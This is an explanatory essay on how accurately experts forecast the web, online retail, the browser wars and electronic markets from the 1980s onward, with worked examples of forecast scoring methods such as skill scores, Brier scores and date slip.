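# How well experts predicted the web, search, smartphones and app stores, and what that means for forecasts about AI agents

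## Platform shifts, and how a forecast about one can be scored

A computing platform is a shared technical base on which many firms build programs and services. Microsoft Windows and the web are examples. In *Mobile Computing*, the economists Bresnahan and Greenstein describe a platform as a set of compatible components that firms and users can rearrange and build applications on. A platform shift happens when most new software moves from one platform to another. Since about 1980, analysts, executives, scholars and officials have tried to predict what each shift would do to the leading firms, how fast people would adopt the new platform, and whether a few large firms or many small ones would end up with the market.

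### From desktop programs to the web

In the early 1990s, personal computer programs ran directly on the operating system. They opened windows and saved files through the system's application programming interfaces (APIs), a fixed set of commands, and a program written for the Windows APIs did not run on a rival system. Developers therefore wrote for the system with the most users, and users bought the system with the most programs. This is a network effect, in which a product becomes more useful to each user as more people use it. In the US government's antitrust case against Microsoft, the court's conclusions of law, which PBS published, held that this "applications barrier to entry" protected Microsoft's share of operating systems for Intel-compatible computers, a share the court put above 95%.

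The web browser got around the barrier. It ran on top of Windows, so nobody had to give up Windows to use it. But it also had its own APIs, and a developer who wrote for the browser could reach people on any operating system. The U.S. Department of Justice built much of its case on this point, arguing that browsers spread as a complement to Windows and, once widespread, made the Windows APIs matter less.

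An interface transition is a different kind of change from a platform shift. It changes how people give instructions to computers, for instance by replacing typing and clicking with touch or speech. The move to the web changed the platform that software ran on but hardly changed the interface. People browsing the web still used a keyboard and mouse, and clicked on links where they had once clicked on menus. Evidence that one kind of change is coming is therefore weak evidence for the other.

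### Three claims inside one prediction

A sentence such as "the web will replace desktop software" can combine separate claims about which incumbents will lose, when the shift will happen, and how concentrated the market will be. Incumbents are the firms that lead their markets when the shift begins, and concentration is the share of a market held by its few largest firms. A forecaster can get any one of these claims right and the others wrong. Much software eventually moved into the browser, yet in April 2000, years after browsers had become common, the court found that Microsoft's share of PC operating systems was still increasing. Anyone who had inferred from the rise of the web that Microsoft would fall quickly would have been wrong about the incumbent, despite being right about the shift.

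Economists disagree about why some incumbents fail. Bresnahan, Greenstein and Henderson describe two standard explanations. Established firms may underinvest because the new product would reduce sales of the old one, or their routines and ways of thinking may make them slow to see the opportunity. The three economists add another explanation, drawn from IBM's experience with the personal computer and Microsoft's with the browser, which concerns assets that the old and new businesses have to share. For example, both businesses share the firm's reputation, and the reputation that serves existing customers may be wrong for new ones.

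Timing is hard to predict for a related reason. In *Technological Competition and the Structure of the Computer Industry*, Bresnahan and Greenstein (1999) studied thirty years of the industry and found that young platforms first served newly founded segments of the market and only later challenged the established platforms. They call this process indirect entry. During the first stage, the incumbent's market share gives little warning of the later challenge.

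Network effects favour a single winner, but Bresnahan and Greenstein argue in *Mobile Computing* that no single platform can be best at both coordinating thousands of developers and exploring new uses, which leaves room for a rival that is run differently. Measured concentration also depends on how the market is defined. The court's figure of more than 95% covered Intel-compatible machines; with Apple's Mac OS included, it found a share "well above eighty percent".

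### Who forecasts, and what they gain

Analyst firms such as Gartner, Forrester and IDC, which sell market research, produce most numerical forecasts. In *How Industry Analysts Shape the Digital Future*, Neil Pollock and Robin Williams of the University of Edinburgh count several hundred such firms in a $6 billion industry. A Forrester analyst told Tech Monitor that the company's security prediction reports sell well and that it reviews their accuracy every year.

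Executives forecast in order to raise money, win customers or discourage rivals. Pollock and Williams (2010), in *The business of expectations*, quote earlier scholars who held that promoters of a technology are often too optimistic because they set their first promises high to attract sponsors, not out of ignorance. Similarly, the head of an incumbent firm gains when customers believe a shift will be slow. Regulators need forecasts to justify acting or holding back. In the browser case, the government had to argue about what browsers would have done to Windows if Microsoft had left them alone. Academics gain publications, and credit if a theory turns out well. Experts who answer an anonymous survey gain almost nothing, so they have less reason to distort their answers but also less reason to work hard on them.

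Some evidence suggests that these interests affect forecasts. Armstrong (2001), in *Evaluating Forecasting Methods*, reports a comparison of 29 Israeli political surveys in which the more independent pollsters were more accurate. In a British multinational, 64% of 45 respondents agreed that "forecasts are frequently politically modified". Both studies are small and neither concerns platform shifts, but their findings are in the expected direction.

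A forecast from an influential source can also affect the outcome it predicts. Pollock and Williams watched an English council choose a software supplier. Gartner's analysts had never heard of the council's favourite and at first advised against it. A second analyst later met the company and was impressed, but by then the first advice had given the doubters an argument, and the council dropped the firm. If enough buyers follow analysts' advice in this way, forecasts of which suppliers will survive become partly self-fulfilling, and a good score no longer proves foresight.

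### Scoring a forecast with numbers

A forecast can be scored only if it has a resolution criterion, a stated test for judging it right or wrong. The *Question writing and submission guidelines* of Metaculus, a public forecasting website, recommend Philip Tetlock's "Clairvoyance Test", which a question passes if a genuine clairvoyant could say definitely whether the event happened. "The web will replace desktop software" fails because it doesn't define "replace". "In five years the new system will have 15% of unit sales, by a named agency's annual count" passes. Even careful question writers make mistakes, and *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 8% of Metaculus questions are annulled.

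Suppose a new system has 3% of a market, and an expert forecasts that it will have 15% in five years. By then it has 60%. The share error, the ratio of the forecast share to the actual share, is 15/60, or 0.25, which means the actual share was four times the forecast.

That sounds like failure, but it leaves out how hard the question was. The usual check is a naive baseline, the forecast that nothing will change. Here the baseline is 3%, and it missed by 57 percentage points where the expert missed by 45. A skill score expresses the gain over the baseline as a fraction of the largest possible gain. Wheatcroft (2019), in *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*, gives the general formula:

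skill = (A_f − A_r) / (A_p − A_r)

A_f is the score of the forecast, A_r that of the reference forecast, and A_p that of a perfect forecast. If the score is the error in percentage points, a perfect forecast scores 0, and the formula gives (45 − 57)/(0 − 57), or about 0.21. A value of 1 means the forecast was perfect, 0 means it was no better than the reference, and a negative value means it was worse. The expert was off by 45 percentage points, but that error was still about 21% smaller than the reference forecast's.

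How much the expert added depends on choices that a careless reader may miss, such as the measure of error. The table scores the same forecast by three reasonable measures.

| Measure of error | Expert (15%) | No change (3%) | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 45 | 57 | 0.21 |
| Squared percentage points | 2,025 | 3,249 | 0.38 |
| Logarithm of the ratio to the actual share | 1.39 | 3.00 | 0.54 |

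An expert who could choose the measure afterwards would choose the last one. *Can we create a `race to the top' for weather forecasts* (2026), a paper on forecasts for small farmers, makes the general point that when reviewers cannot see the method behind a claim of skill, forecasters have an incentive to use whichever method makes them look best.

The choice of baseline can be abused in the same way. Suppose the new system had been growing by half every year before the expert made the forecast. Continuing that trend gives about 23% after five years, an error of 37 points, and the expert's skill against this baseline is 1 − 45/37, or about −0.21. Armstrong's rule is to test a method against reasonable alternatives, and "no change" may be too weak a baseline for a system already growing quickly.

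A forecast of no change is often a strong one. Armstrong cites a study of yearly sales for 98 consumer products in which the no-change forecast was as accurate as any of the five other methods tested. He also describes J. P. Finley, a US Army sergeant who forecast tornadoes in 1884. Finley was right 917 times out of 934. He would have been right 920 times if he had always forecast "no tornado", but he would have missed all 14 tornadoes, 11 of which he actually predicted. Platform shifts are also rare, so a forecast of "no shift this year" would be right in nearly every year but would miss every shift.

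Date slip measures the same error in time, as the number of years between the date forecast for a level and the date the market reached it. Suppose that in the first case the system's share started at 3% and was 5%, 9%, 15%, 33% and 60% in the next five years. The expert expected 15% in year five, but the share reached it in year three, a slip of two years. The fourfold share error and the two-year slip describe the same mistake, but the first sounds far worse because the share was climbing steeply.

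In a slow market the contrast is reversed. Suppose a second expert forecasts a 50% share by year five, but the share is 8% that year and reaches 50% only in year twelve. The slip is seven years. At year five the expert's error is 42 points, against 5 for a forecast of no change, which gives a skill of −7.4 even though the expert was right about where the market was heading. If the system never reaches 50%, the slip has no final value, only a minimum that grows each year.

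Averaging the ratios of the two errors also needs care, because a ratio becomes enormous when the baseline is almost right and can't be computed when the baseline is exactly right. *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* points out that ratios of this kind have an undefined mean. Armstrong and Collopy (1992), in *Error Measures For Generalizing About Forecasting Methods*, recommend the geometric mean of the ratios for comparing errors across many series. For the two invented experts, the ratios are 0.79 and 8.4. Their ordinary average is 4.6 and their geometric mean is about 2.6, because the second expert's much larger ratio has less effect on the geometric mean.

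### Why so few forecasts get a fair score

The Brier score is a standard way to score forecasts that state a probability, as weather forecasts do. It is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. One result is very little evidence of a forecast's quality, because an event with a 70% chance fails to happen three times in ten. As Bosse and colleagues note, telling a good 70% forecast from a poor 60% one takes outcomes across many questions.

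If the true chance is 70%, the better forecaster has an average squared error of 0.21 and the worse one 0.22, but the gap between them varies by about 0.09 from question to question through luck. Telling them apart by the usual standard of two standard errors takes more than 300 independent questions. There have been only a handful of platform shifts since 1980, and they were not independent of one another. Skill scores can also mislead in small samples. Wheatcroft shows that when two equally good forecasters are compared by squared error over ten outcomes, the skill score averages −0.25, although it should be zero.

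Most forecasts of platform shifts never reach this stage because they don't include a probability. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked at past forecasts reaching ten years or more ahead and found it difficult to learn much from them, because forecasters had often stated them too imprecisely to judge and had rarely given probabilities.

Vague wording makes it hard to prove a forecaster wrong. Tetlock (2015), in *Revolutionizing the Assessment of Alpha-Pundits*, had panels of readers translate pundits' phrases into probabilities, and their readings of "distinct possibility" ranged from 20% to 80%. A pundit who uses the phrase can claim credit if the event happens and point to the word "possibility" if it does not. Dates and definitions can be just as vague. Pollock and Williams describe a Gartner analyst who read his old predictions aloud at a conference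 and asked for a show of hands on each. When few hands went up for one of them, he asked about a weaker version, and a few more people raised theirs. The audience laughed, and the failed predictions did not seem to harm the analyst.

People often list famous blunders instead of scoring forecasts, quoting eminent people who dismissed a machine that everyone now owns. Such lists cannot show how often experts err, because their compilers choose quotations that are funny in hindsight and leave out the sound forecasts and the dull ones. They also overrepresent scepticism about things that succeeded, since it makes a better joke than enthusiasm for a product that nobody remembers.

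Lists of brilliant predictions have the same defect, because they leave out the forecasters' misses. *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (Denrell and Fang, 2010) uses a model, two laboratory experiments and data on professional forecasters to show that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgement. People who overreact to signals make extreme forecasts more often, so they are over-represented among those who got an extreme event right. Suppose there are 100 possible platform shifts, and five of them happen. A forecaster who predicts all 100 has five hits and 95 misses. A careful forecaster who predicts three and gets two right has a much better hit rate, but looks worse if only hits are counted.

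To avoid picking forecasts because of how they turned out, researchers can set the selection rule before looking at the outcomes, as studies that score large samples try to do. Forecasts picked one at a time can show how a particular mistake came about, including what the forecaster believed and which belief was wrong, but not how common the mistake is.

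## Home information services, the web and online sales: forecasts from 1980 to 2002

### Videotex

Years before the web, many firms expected people to read the news, bank and shop from home through videotex. Videotex was a two-way service that sent pages of text and simple graphics over a phone line or cable to a television set or special terminal. Teletext was the one-way version. In 1982 the Institute for the Future, a Californian research organisation, published a book-length study of both, funded by the National Science Foundation.

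Two reporters gave different versions of the study's main number. Reinhold (1982), in the New York Times story *Technology Could Transform*, wrote that 40% of US households would have two-way videotex by the end of the century. Walton (1982), in the Education Week story *Video Merger of Home and School Is Envisioned*, wrote that close to 40% could use teletext by the early 1990s. The study may have contained both estimates, or one reporter may have mixed them up. The two forecasts differ in service and date, and Walton's also counts people who could use the service whether or not they did.

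The study also described home life in 1998, and Pew Research Center's *32 years ago, experts foresaw much of today’s digital world* compares that description with what happened. The researchers expected people to use these services for messages, information, shopping and banking. Programmers and data analysts would work from home without fixed hours. News bulletins would cover only the topics a reader cared about, music would arrive on demand, and companies would receive data about the household's habits. All of that is familiar now. The researchers also expected regular electronic referenda, hundreds of slates of candidates in place of two parties, and a home computer that reordered paper towels every week at the best price it could find. None of those had become common when Pew made the comparison.

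Whether the 40% estimate was accurate depends on what counts as videotex. If the word means the services of the 1980s, the forecast failed completely, because nearly all of them had closed long before 2000. But Walton notes that the researchers also used the word for any system that brings electronic information into the home, which would include the internet. Nextgov's *Groups still falling through the Net* (2000) reports a Commerce Department finding that 41.5% of US households had internet access in August 2000, which gives a share error of 40/41.5, or 0.96, over eighteen years. The close match was partly luck, since the figure had been only 26.2% in December 1998 and the researchers had not foreseen the internet.

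The companies that built videotex lost a great deal of money. Knight Ridder, a newspaper group, and AT&T opened a service called Viewtron in Miami in October 1983. Customers needed a terminal that cost $600 to $900 and did nothing else, according to Poynter (2003). They also paid $12 a month plus, at first, $1 an hour for the phone line. After a year Viewtron had 2,700 subscribers. In 1985 the company began selling software that let owners of ordinary personal computers connect. By March 1986 Viewtron had more than 20,000 subscribers, most of them gained in the previous six months, according to Los Angeles Times' *Knight-Ridder is closing its videotext service* (1986). Knight Ridder closed it anyway, after spending about $50 million.

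Times Mirror, which owned the Los Angeles Times, ran a rival called Gateway. Its managing editor later explained the failure in AJR's *The Videotex Debacle* (1994). The company tested the service on 300 households and found demand, but they paid nothing, so the test did not show what anyone would pay. Once Gateway charged, about 60% of subscribers left each month. Some had received bills of more than $50. The service tied up the phone line and broke down often. Advertisers insisted on exact copies of their logos, which took so long to load over slow modems that paying customers were furious.

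The 1982 forecast depended on advertising, which the institute's researchers called the "key driving force" because advertisers' money would hold down the price to subscribers. They were probably right about that, but the advertisers did not come. Pew attributes videotex's failure more to slow speeds and the lack of common standards. Videotex did catch on in France, where the Minitel terminal spread quickly.

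Gateway's editor concluded in 1994 that online news would stay small until a company invested enough to create a national mass medium. Gateway's staff had to write, license or edit what appeared on the service. The web grew differently because anyone with a server could publish on it, which created a network effect between readers and publishers. The videotex forecasters had a good idea of what people would want to do but not of who would supply it.

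Poynter cites a study by the consultants Booz Allen & Hamilton that predicted $50 billion to $60 billion of electronic retailing by the mid-1990s. Forrester later counted only $7.8 billion for 1998. Sales seem to have passed $50 billion between 2000 and 2003, five to eight years later than predicted.

Forecasters also expected videotex to kill newspapers. When Viewtron closed, the Los Angeles Times' *Old Demons at Bay* found newspaper executives delighted that the threat had gone away. The threat returned with the web, and according to Quartz, daily newspaper circulation has fallen by more than half in most developed countries since 2000. The forecast of decline was at least fifteen years early, but the executives were wrong to take one system's failure as evidence that the danger had passed.

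### The sceptics

Clifford Stoll, an astrophysicist and computer security expert, wrote the best-known dismissal of the web in Newsweek of 27 February 1995, under the headline "The Internet? Bah!" He answered the idea that people would soon buy books and newspapers online with "Uh, sure" (The 1995 Blog, 2017). His reasons, in a passage Hasnain reposted in *Why the Web Won't Be Nirvana*, were that his local mall did more business in an afternoon than the whole internet did in a month, that there was no trustworthy way to send money online, and that the network had no salespeople.

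The first two points may well have been accurate in February 1995. Amazon opened that July, and by 1998 online sales were about $650 million a month by Forrester's count, more than any mall takes in an afternoon. Stoll had in effect forecast no change, although the number of web users had, by one estimate, risen from 1 million to 8 million in a year. He correctly expected much of what people read online to be unreliable, but this did not keep them away as he thought it would. He later called the column a "howler".

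Robert Metcalfe took a bigger risk by giving a date. He had developed Ethernet, the standard way of connecting computers in an office, and wrote a column for the trade paper InfoWorld. In December 1995 he predicted that the internet would "go spectacularly supernova and in 1996 catastrophically collapse" (quoted by Elon University). Bradner (1997), in *Was Bob a year too early?*, objected that the internet is a collection of separate service providers, any of which can have serious trouble without bringing down the rest.

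Metcalfe was the only famous sceptic whose forecast could be checked against a single number. His test for a collapse was a "gigalapse", a single outage in which users lost a billion hours. In the worst outage of 1996, at America Online in August, they lost 118 million. In *Eating My Collapse Column*, Metcalfe (1997) conceded that he had been wrong and described eating the column with a spoon in front of about 1,000 people at a web conference. He still stood by his warning that providers needed to cooperate more.

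Metcalfe still expected the web to keep growing in the long run. Khare (1996), in *Metcalfe reiterates Inet collapse theory*, relays a later column in which Metcalfe endorsed a forecast by the analyst firm IDC of more than 200 million web users by 2000. IDC analyst Frank Gens expected a "hangover" in 1996, with a fifth of Fortune 500 companies' commercial websites closing or ceasing to grow.

In *Why most economists' predictions are wrong* (Red Herring, June 1998), the economist Paul Krugman forecast that internet growth would slow drastically because "most people have nothing to say to each other". He also predicted that by 2005 or so it would be clear that the internet's effect on the economy was "no greater than the fax machine's".

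People who quote the line usually leave out the argument around it. Krugman had gone back to *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by the futurist Herman Kahn, which listed 100 innovations as very likely by the end of the century. By Krugman's count only about a third had arrived, and he could not think of an important new technology missing from the list, so Kahn's errors were all on the optimistic side. That record is a reasonable base rate for a new technology. But Krugman also noted that the successes were mainly in information processing, which includes the internet. The record for information technology alone would have supported optimism about the internet.

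Krugman's forecast that the internet's growth would slow was plainly wrong. Quartz gives about 361 million users worldwide in 2000 and nearly two billion in 2010. His claim about the internet's effect on the economy is harder to score because he never said how to measure it. Snopes calls the prediction wildly inaccurate and quotes the writers Steven Levitt and Stephen Dubner, who pointed to the stock market value of Google, Amazon and Facebook. Looking back 25 years later, Krugman accepted that he had been wrong about growth, but argued that US productivity statistics showed only a modest and short-lived gain from information technology. His defence has some force, because a technology can make a few firms very rich without making the average worker much more productive. However, few readers in 1998 would have understood his comparison with the fax machine as a claim about productivity.

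### The enthusiasts

On 26 May 1995 Bill Gates, then head of Microsoft, sent his senior staff a memo called "The Internet Tidal Wave", which Petri's *20 Years Later* reprints. Gates called the internet the most important development since the IBM PC of 1981 and described how users attract content, which in turn attracts more users. He expected virtually every PC to connect to the internet and HTML, the language of web pages, to become the standard for presenting information, and both forecasts held up well.

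Gates was less accurate about how homes would connect. He expected an "explosion" in ISDN, a faster kind of digital phone line, but NTIA's *Falling Through the Net* (2000) shows that by 2000 Americans with high-speed access mostly used cable or DSL, another technology for phone lines. He was more cautious about cable, writing that sending data from the home back up the line was still the hardest problem and that nobody knew when operators would pay to solve it. The Institute for the Future had been much bolder in 1982, when its researchers expected 10 million homes to have two-way cable by 1990, according to Library Systems Newsletter's *Two-way cable growth forecast* (1982).

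Six months after the memo, Gates published *The Road Ahead* with Nathan Myhrvold and Peter Rinearson. Rinearson told GeekWire that "internet" appeared only a couple of times in the hardback. He may have exaggerated a little, because Elon University reproduces a passage from the 1995 edition about how the internet would improve. But the book was mainly about an "information highway", and Microsoft had hoped that its own online service, MSN, would be the way onto it. The writers went over every sentence for the 1996 paperback and added 20,000 words.

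GeekWire's *The Road Ahead at 30* (2025) judges the vision in Gates's book essentially right. The book described video on demand, software agents that learn a user's habits, and a pocket computer with messages, maps and a camera. Rinearson agrees that it was accurate "painted broadly", but he co-wrote it, and broad forecasts without dates are easy to get right. The misses GeekWire lists are mostly things nobody turned out to want, such as checking online which vending machine has a favourite drink in stock. Gates was too cautious in one passage, where he doubted that programs would recreate elements of human intelligence in his lifetime. He now calls AI the biggest technological advance of his lifetime.

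Even enthusiastic analysts underestimated how many people would use the internet. The investment bank Morgan Stanley expected about 152 million internet users by 2000, as Tech Monitor reported, and IDC expected more than 200 million web users. The actual figure was about 361 million, which gives share errors (forecast divided by actual) of 0.42 and 0.55. Blockworks' *Friday charts* recalls a larger underestimate over a longer period. In 1995 Mary Meeker, the Morgan Stanley analyst famous for her optimism about the internet, predicted that 7% of the world's population would be online by 2010. The actual share was 29%, about four times as high.

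Forecasters disagreed about how many Americans were already online. In 1996, New Networks Institute's *Inter-NOT* argued that the number was 15 million, not the commonly used 25 million. Any error in the starting count would carry into a forecast, but growth was so fast that uncertainty about the growth rate mattered more.

### Scoring the online sales forecasts

Online sales are the best numerical case from the period, because Forrester published dated forecasts in dollars and later published its own counts. For 1998 the company estimated that US consumers would spend $7.8 billion online, including travel but excluding cars. InternetNews' *Travel, Online Retail Will Be a $108 Billion Business by 2003* reported Forrester's forecast of $108 billion for 2003. In 1999 Forrester's *Online Retail To Reach $184 Billion By 2004* extended the forecast by a year. In 2000 its *The Web And Web-Enabled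 Devices Will Generate $269 Billion In Sales* put 2003 purchases made on PCs alone at $154 billion, 43% above the total it had forecast for that year two years earlier.

Forrester later counted $95.7 billion for 2003. It also described its 2010 forecast of $316 billion as more than double the 2004 level, so by its count sales in 2004 were below $158 billion. The table applies the measures from the previous section to these figures. "No change" means that sales stay at the level of the year in which Forrester made the forecast.

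| Forecast made | Target year | Forecast | Later count | Ratio of forecast to count | Skill against no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 2003 | $108bn | $95.7bn | 1.13 | 0.86 |
| 1999 | 2004 | $184bn | under $158bn | over 1.16 | about 0.8 at best |
| 2000 | 2003 | $154bn | $95.7bn | 1.61 | −0.15 |

The 1998 forecast was very good. It required sales to grow about fourteenfold, and they grew about twelvefold. The 2000 forecast looked only three years ahead but did worse than assuming no growth. It was off by $58 billion, while assuming that sales would stay at their 2000 level of about $45 billion would have been off by $51 billion.

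That negative score depends on measuring the error in dollars. Measured by the logarithm of the ratio of forecast to actual sales, the 2000 forecast has a skill of 0.37, because 1.6 times too high is a smaller miss than 2.1 times too low. By either measure, though, Forrester's forecast for 2003 got worse as 2003 approached. Between the two forecasts, its estimates of current sales had more than doubled each year, from $7.8 billion to $20.2 billion to about $45 billion. The analysts assumed that growth would slow to about 50% a year, and it slowed to about 29%. Extending the earlier trend would have given a forecast of nearly $500 billion for 2003.

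In its 1999 forecast, Forrester expected the number of households shopping online to rise from 17 million to 49 million by 2004. Its sales figures, divided by the number of households, imply that average spending would also triple, from about $1,200 to about $3,800 a year. Either assumption might have been reasonable by itself, but the sales forecast depends on the product of the two, so their errors multiply.

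The delays were modest. If sales after 2003 grew by the 19% a year that Forrester then expected, they passed $108 billion in 2004, a year later than forecast, and $154 billion in 2006, three years later than forecast. A second count in Forrester's press releases suggests slightly faster growth in 2004, which would shorten the second delay to about two years. The longest-range forecast made in 2000 was the least accurate. It predicted sales of $269 billion in 2005, but Forrester later projected only about $230 billion for 2008.

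A serious weakness of this comparison is that Forrester supplied both the forecasts and the outcomes. Another Forrester estimate for 2003 was more than $100 billion, but in October 2003 Poynter put annual US online retail sales at $70 billion. By that figure, the 1998 forecast was 54% too high rather than 13%. The Census Bureau's official series is independent of Forrester, but it excludes travel, so its lower totals cover a narrower market than the one Forrester forecast.

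Forecasts of trade between businesses were far larger and much harder to check. RCPmag's *Forrester* (1998) reports a prediction that US business trade on the internet would grow from $43 billion in 1998 to $1.3 trillion in 2003, more than 9% of all business sales. Whether that forecast looks right could depend on whether the count includes orders sent over private electronic links, which companies had used since before the web. Including those orders makes the total much higher.

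Metcalfe had complained about the same problem in 1996, when IDC forecast $150 billion to $200 billion of internet commerce for 2000. He thought IDC's definition was too broad, because it included goods ordered online but paid for elsewhere and purchases that began with browsing and ended in a shop, as well as goods ordered and delivered online. Forrester's 2000 forecast was broader still, adding $378 billion of offline sales that the internet would "influence" by 2005. That figure could not be disproved, because shops don't record what influenced a purchase.

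### Netscape, Microsoft and the browser

The most closely watched forecast about an incumbent was that the browser would make Windows unimportant. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the browser company Netscape, supposedly boasted that the browser would reduce Windows to a set of "poorly debugged device drivers", the small programs that let a computer run its screen or printer. The 1995 Blog's *25 years on Bill Gates Internet Tidal Wave memo* (2020) also says "supposedly", so the exact words are uncertain.

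Microsoft's chief executive, Bill Gates, shared the idea behind them. In the May 1995 memo he wrote that Netscape had 70% of browser use and was moving the key programming interface into the browser to "commoditize the underlying operating system". Netscape had an obvious interest in saying that Windows was doomed. Gates was writing to his own staff, and although he may have exaggerated the threat to get them moving, the agreement of both sides is better evidence than Netscape's boast alone.

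Microsoft then acted on the forecast by giving away its own browser, Internet Explorer, and bundling it with Windows. Petri adds that Microsoft worked to improve the browser and supported some new web standards before Netscape did. Netscape made its browser free and eventually released the code to outside programmers. By 2015 the Netscape name survived only as a web portal owned by AOL.

The US government's case against Microsoft, filed in May 1998, relied on the same forecast, but nobody could check the government's version because Microsoft had interfered. According to Farquhar, the government did not get the break-up it wanted but won concessions in a settlement, and Google's Chrome browser eventually overtook Internet Explorer.

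Netscape's claim was wrong about the 1990s, since Windows still dominated PCs in 2000 and Netscape, which was supposed to benefit, had lost. But the forecast partly caused its own failure. If Gates had thought the browser harmless, Microsoft might have left Netscape alone, and the prediction might have come true. *20 Years Ago Today* (2015), a web designer's post on the memo's anniversary, says Microsoft's control of the browser held back the threat to desktop software for about fifteen years. Anyone forecasting the fall of an incumbent also has to forecast its response, and Microsoft had the money and distribution to respond quickly.

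By 2015 Microsoft no longer controlled how people reached the internet. Petri blames a decade of antitrust battles, which it says gave Google and Apple room to grow, and notes that far more people were going online with mobile devices than with PCs. In one paragraph near the end of his 1995 survey of competitors, Gates had mentioned a "scary possibility", that somebody would build a machine much cheaper than a PC and just powerful enough for the web. Microsoft spent the following years competing with Netscape. In 2015 it still led the market for office software and was rushing to put its programs on its rivals' phones.

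## Online markets, middlemen and concentration: predictions from 1987 to 2010 and the evidence since

Forrester's analysts forecast how much people would buy online. Economists and management scholars took on the harder questions of who would sell, what prices they would charge, and whether shops and other middlemen would still stand between makers and buyers. All their theories started from the fact that computers make information cheaper to find and send, and the earliest appeared several years before the web.

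### Cheaper coordination

*Electronic Markets and Electronic Hierarchies* (Malone, Yates and Benjamin, 1986; full article 1987) compared two ways for a firm to obtain a part or a service. The firm can choose among many competing sellers in a market, or it can use a hierarchy, in which managers arrange supply from a single supplier, often part of the same company. Market suppliers tend to have lower production costs because they can spread the cost of their equipment over more customers. But coordination costs more in a market because the buyer has to find suppliers, compare them and guard against dishonest ones.

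Computers lower the cost of coordination both within firms and in markets, but markets need more coordination and so save more. Suppose a firm can make a part for $100 and spend $10 on coordination, or use a supplier that can make it for $85 but costs $30 to find and supervise. The firm makes the part itself, because $110 is less than $115. If computers halve both coordination costs, the totals become $105 and $100, and the firm buys the part. The three scholars therefore predicted an overall shift from firms to markets, except for products that are hard to describe or tailored to one buyer. For those, they expected computers to tie the buyer and its supplier more closely together.

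Their most striking evidence came from air travel. After airlines introduced computerised reservation systems, travel agents' share of bookings rose from 35% to 70%, because an agent could now search many flights at once. The shift to this first large electronic market therefore made middlemen more important.

Malone and colleagues also expected competition and law to push sellers' electronic markets towards neutrality, as had happened with airline reservations. United Airlines' first reservation system let travel agents book only United flights. American Airlines responded with one that covered every airline but listed American's flights first, and United copied it. Rival airlines and the US regulator eventually forced both to drop the bias.

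*The Impact of IT on Market Information and Transparency* later compared air travel with securities trading. It found that both markets had become more transparent, partly because of technology and partly because of pressure from competitors and institutions. Bias can last where that pressure is weak. For example, Amazon, the largest online retailer in the United States, sells prominent places in its search results.

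Other scholars doubted the shift to markets. In 1993, Eric Clemons and colleagues argued that firms would buy more from outside but from fewer suppliers, in long relationships. Nissen (2001) describes this "move to the middle" hypothesis in *Beyond electronic disintermediation through multi-agent systems*. He saw many companies using the new technology to tie themselves more closely to existing partners. Neither side gave a date or a quantity, so nobody can score the two forecasts against each other.

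### Cheaper search

Bakos (1997), in *Reducing Buyer Search Costs*, worked out what would happen to prices. His model arranges the varieties of a product around a circle, with many sellers spread evenly along it and each buyer's ideal variety at some point on it. A buyer incurs a search cost, c, to discover one more seller's product and price. The buyer also incurs what Bakos calls a "fit" cost of t for each unit of distance between the product bought and the ideal.

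Suppose the best offer found so far has a price plus fit cost of K, and every seller charges p. The expected gain from one more search is (K − p)²/t. A buyer keeps looking while this gain exceeds c, and so accepts any offer for which K is no more than p + √(ct). That means each seller can attract only buyers within a distance of √(c/t). A seller who raises the price loses the customers at the edge of this range, and the price at which the loss just cancels the gain is

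p = √(ct)

Production costs nothing in the model, so the whole price is profit. The table shows the result for a product with t = $100.

| Cost of one search | Searches made | Price | Spent on searching | Fit cost | Total cost to buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | 5 | $10 | $5 | $5 | $20 |
| $0.25 | 10 | $5 | $2.50 | $2.50 | $10 |
| $0.01 | 50 | $1 | $0.50 | $0.50 | $2 |

In Bakos's model, search costs must fall by three quarters to halve the price. Buyers then look at more offers, spend less on searching overall, and find products that suit them better, while sellers lose the full amount of the price drop. But if search costs are so high that buyers stay out of the market, lowering them brings in customers, and both sides gain. Bakos thought the job market might contain such cases, and noted that online job listings had grown from about 15,000 in 1994 to half a million in mid-1996.

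Sellers as a group therefore have reason to resist these markets. In 1987 large American trading firms successfully opposed a computerised price-quotation system for Eurobonds, and dealers delayed such systems into the mid-1990s. About half of the music shops covered by an early price-comparison program withdrew from it. But a single seller may profit by being the first to open an electronic marketplace and charging buyers to use it, so sellers may create these markets even though they hurt sellers as a group.

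All the sellers in this model have the same costs, so they charge the same price and each expects an equal share of the customers. The model can predict a fall in prices, but its assumptions rule out a dominant seller or a spread of prices for the same product.

### Forecasts about middlemen

Disintermediation is the removal of middlemen between buyer and seller, such as shops, travel agents and brokers. In 1993 the management writer Thomas Davenport called human intermediaries inefficient for fairly structured transactions "such as stock brokerage, parts locating, and even finding a home" (quoted by Nissen). Benjamin and Wigand warned in *Electronic Markets and Virtual Value Chains on the Information Superhighway* (1995) that every middleman between manufacturer and consumer might be threatened once the network reached people's homes, most likely over ten years. Robert Benjamin had also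 worked on the 1986 paper.

Bill Gates gave the idea its popular name in the chapter "Friction-Free Capitalism" of *The Road Ahead*. In the passage Elon University reproduces, he predicted "a shopper's heaven" in which buyers could compare all the goods for sale in the world, and often only the buyer and the seller would be involved in a sale. He expected online shopping to take many years to reduce the number of middlemen significantly, and he was right to be cautious.

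Gates also called the network the "universal middleman". He did not ask who would own it or what the owner would charge, although a firm in that position could become a gatekeeper, controlling other businesses' access to customers and setting the terms.

Bakos (1998), in *The Emerging Role of Electronic Marketplaces on the Internet*, expected lower prices but, contrary to the forecast of disintermediation, predicted that new electronic middlemen would more than make up for any that disappeared. Bailey and Bakos (1997), in *An Exploratory Study of the Emerging Role of Electronic Intermediaries*, had already given one reason. If 1,000 buyers each have to contact 100 sellers, they make 100,000 contacts. A middleman who contacts every buyer and every seller once makes 1,100. Cheaper communication doesn't change these numbers.

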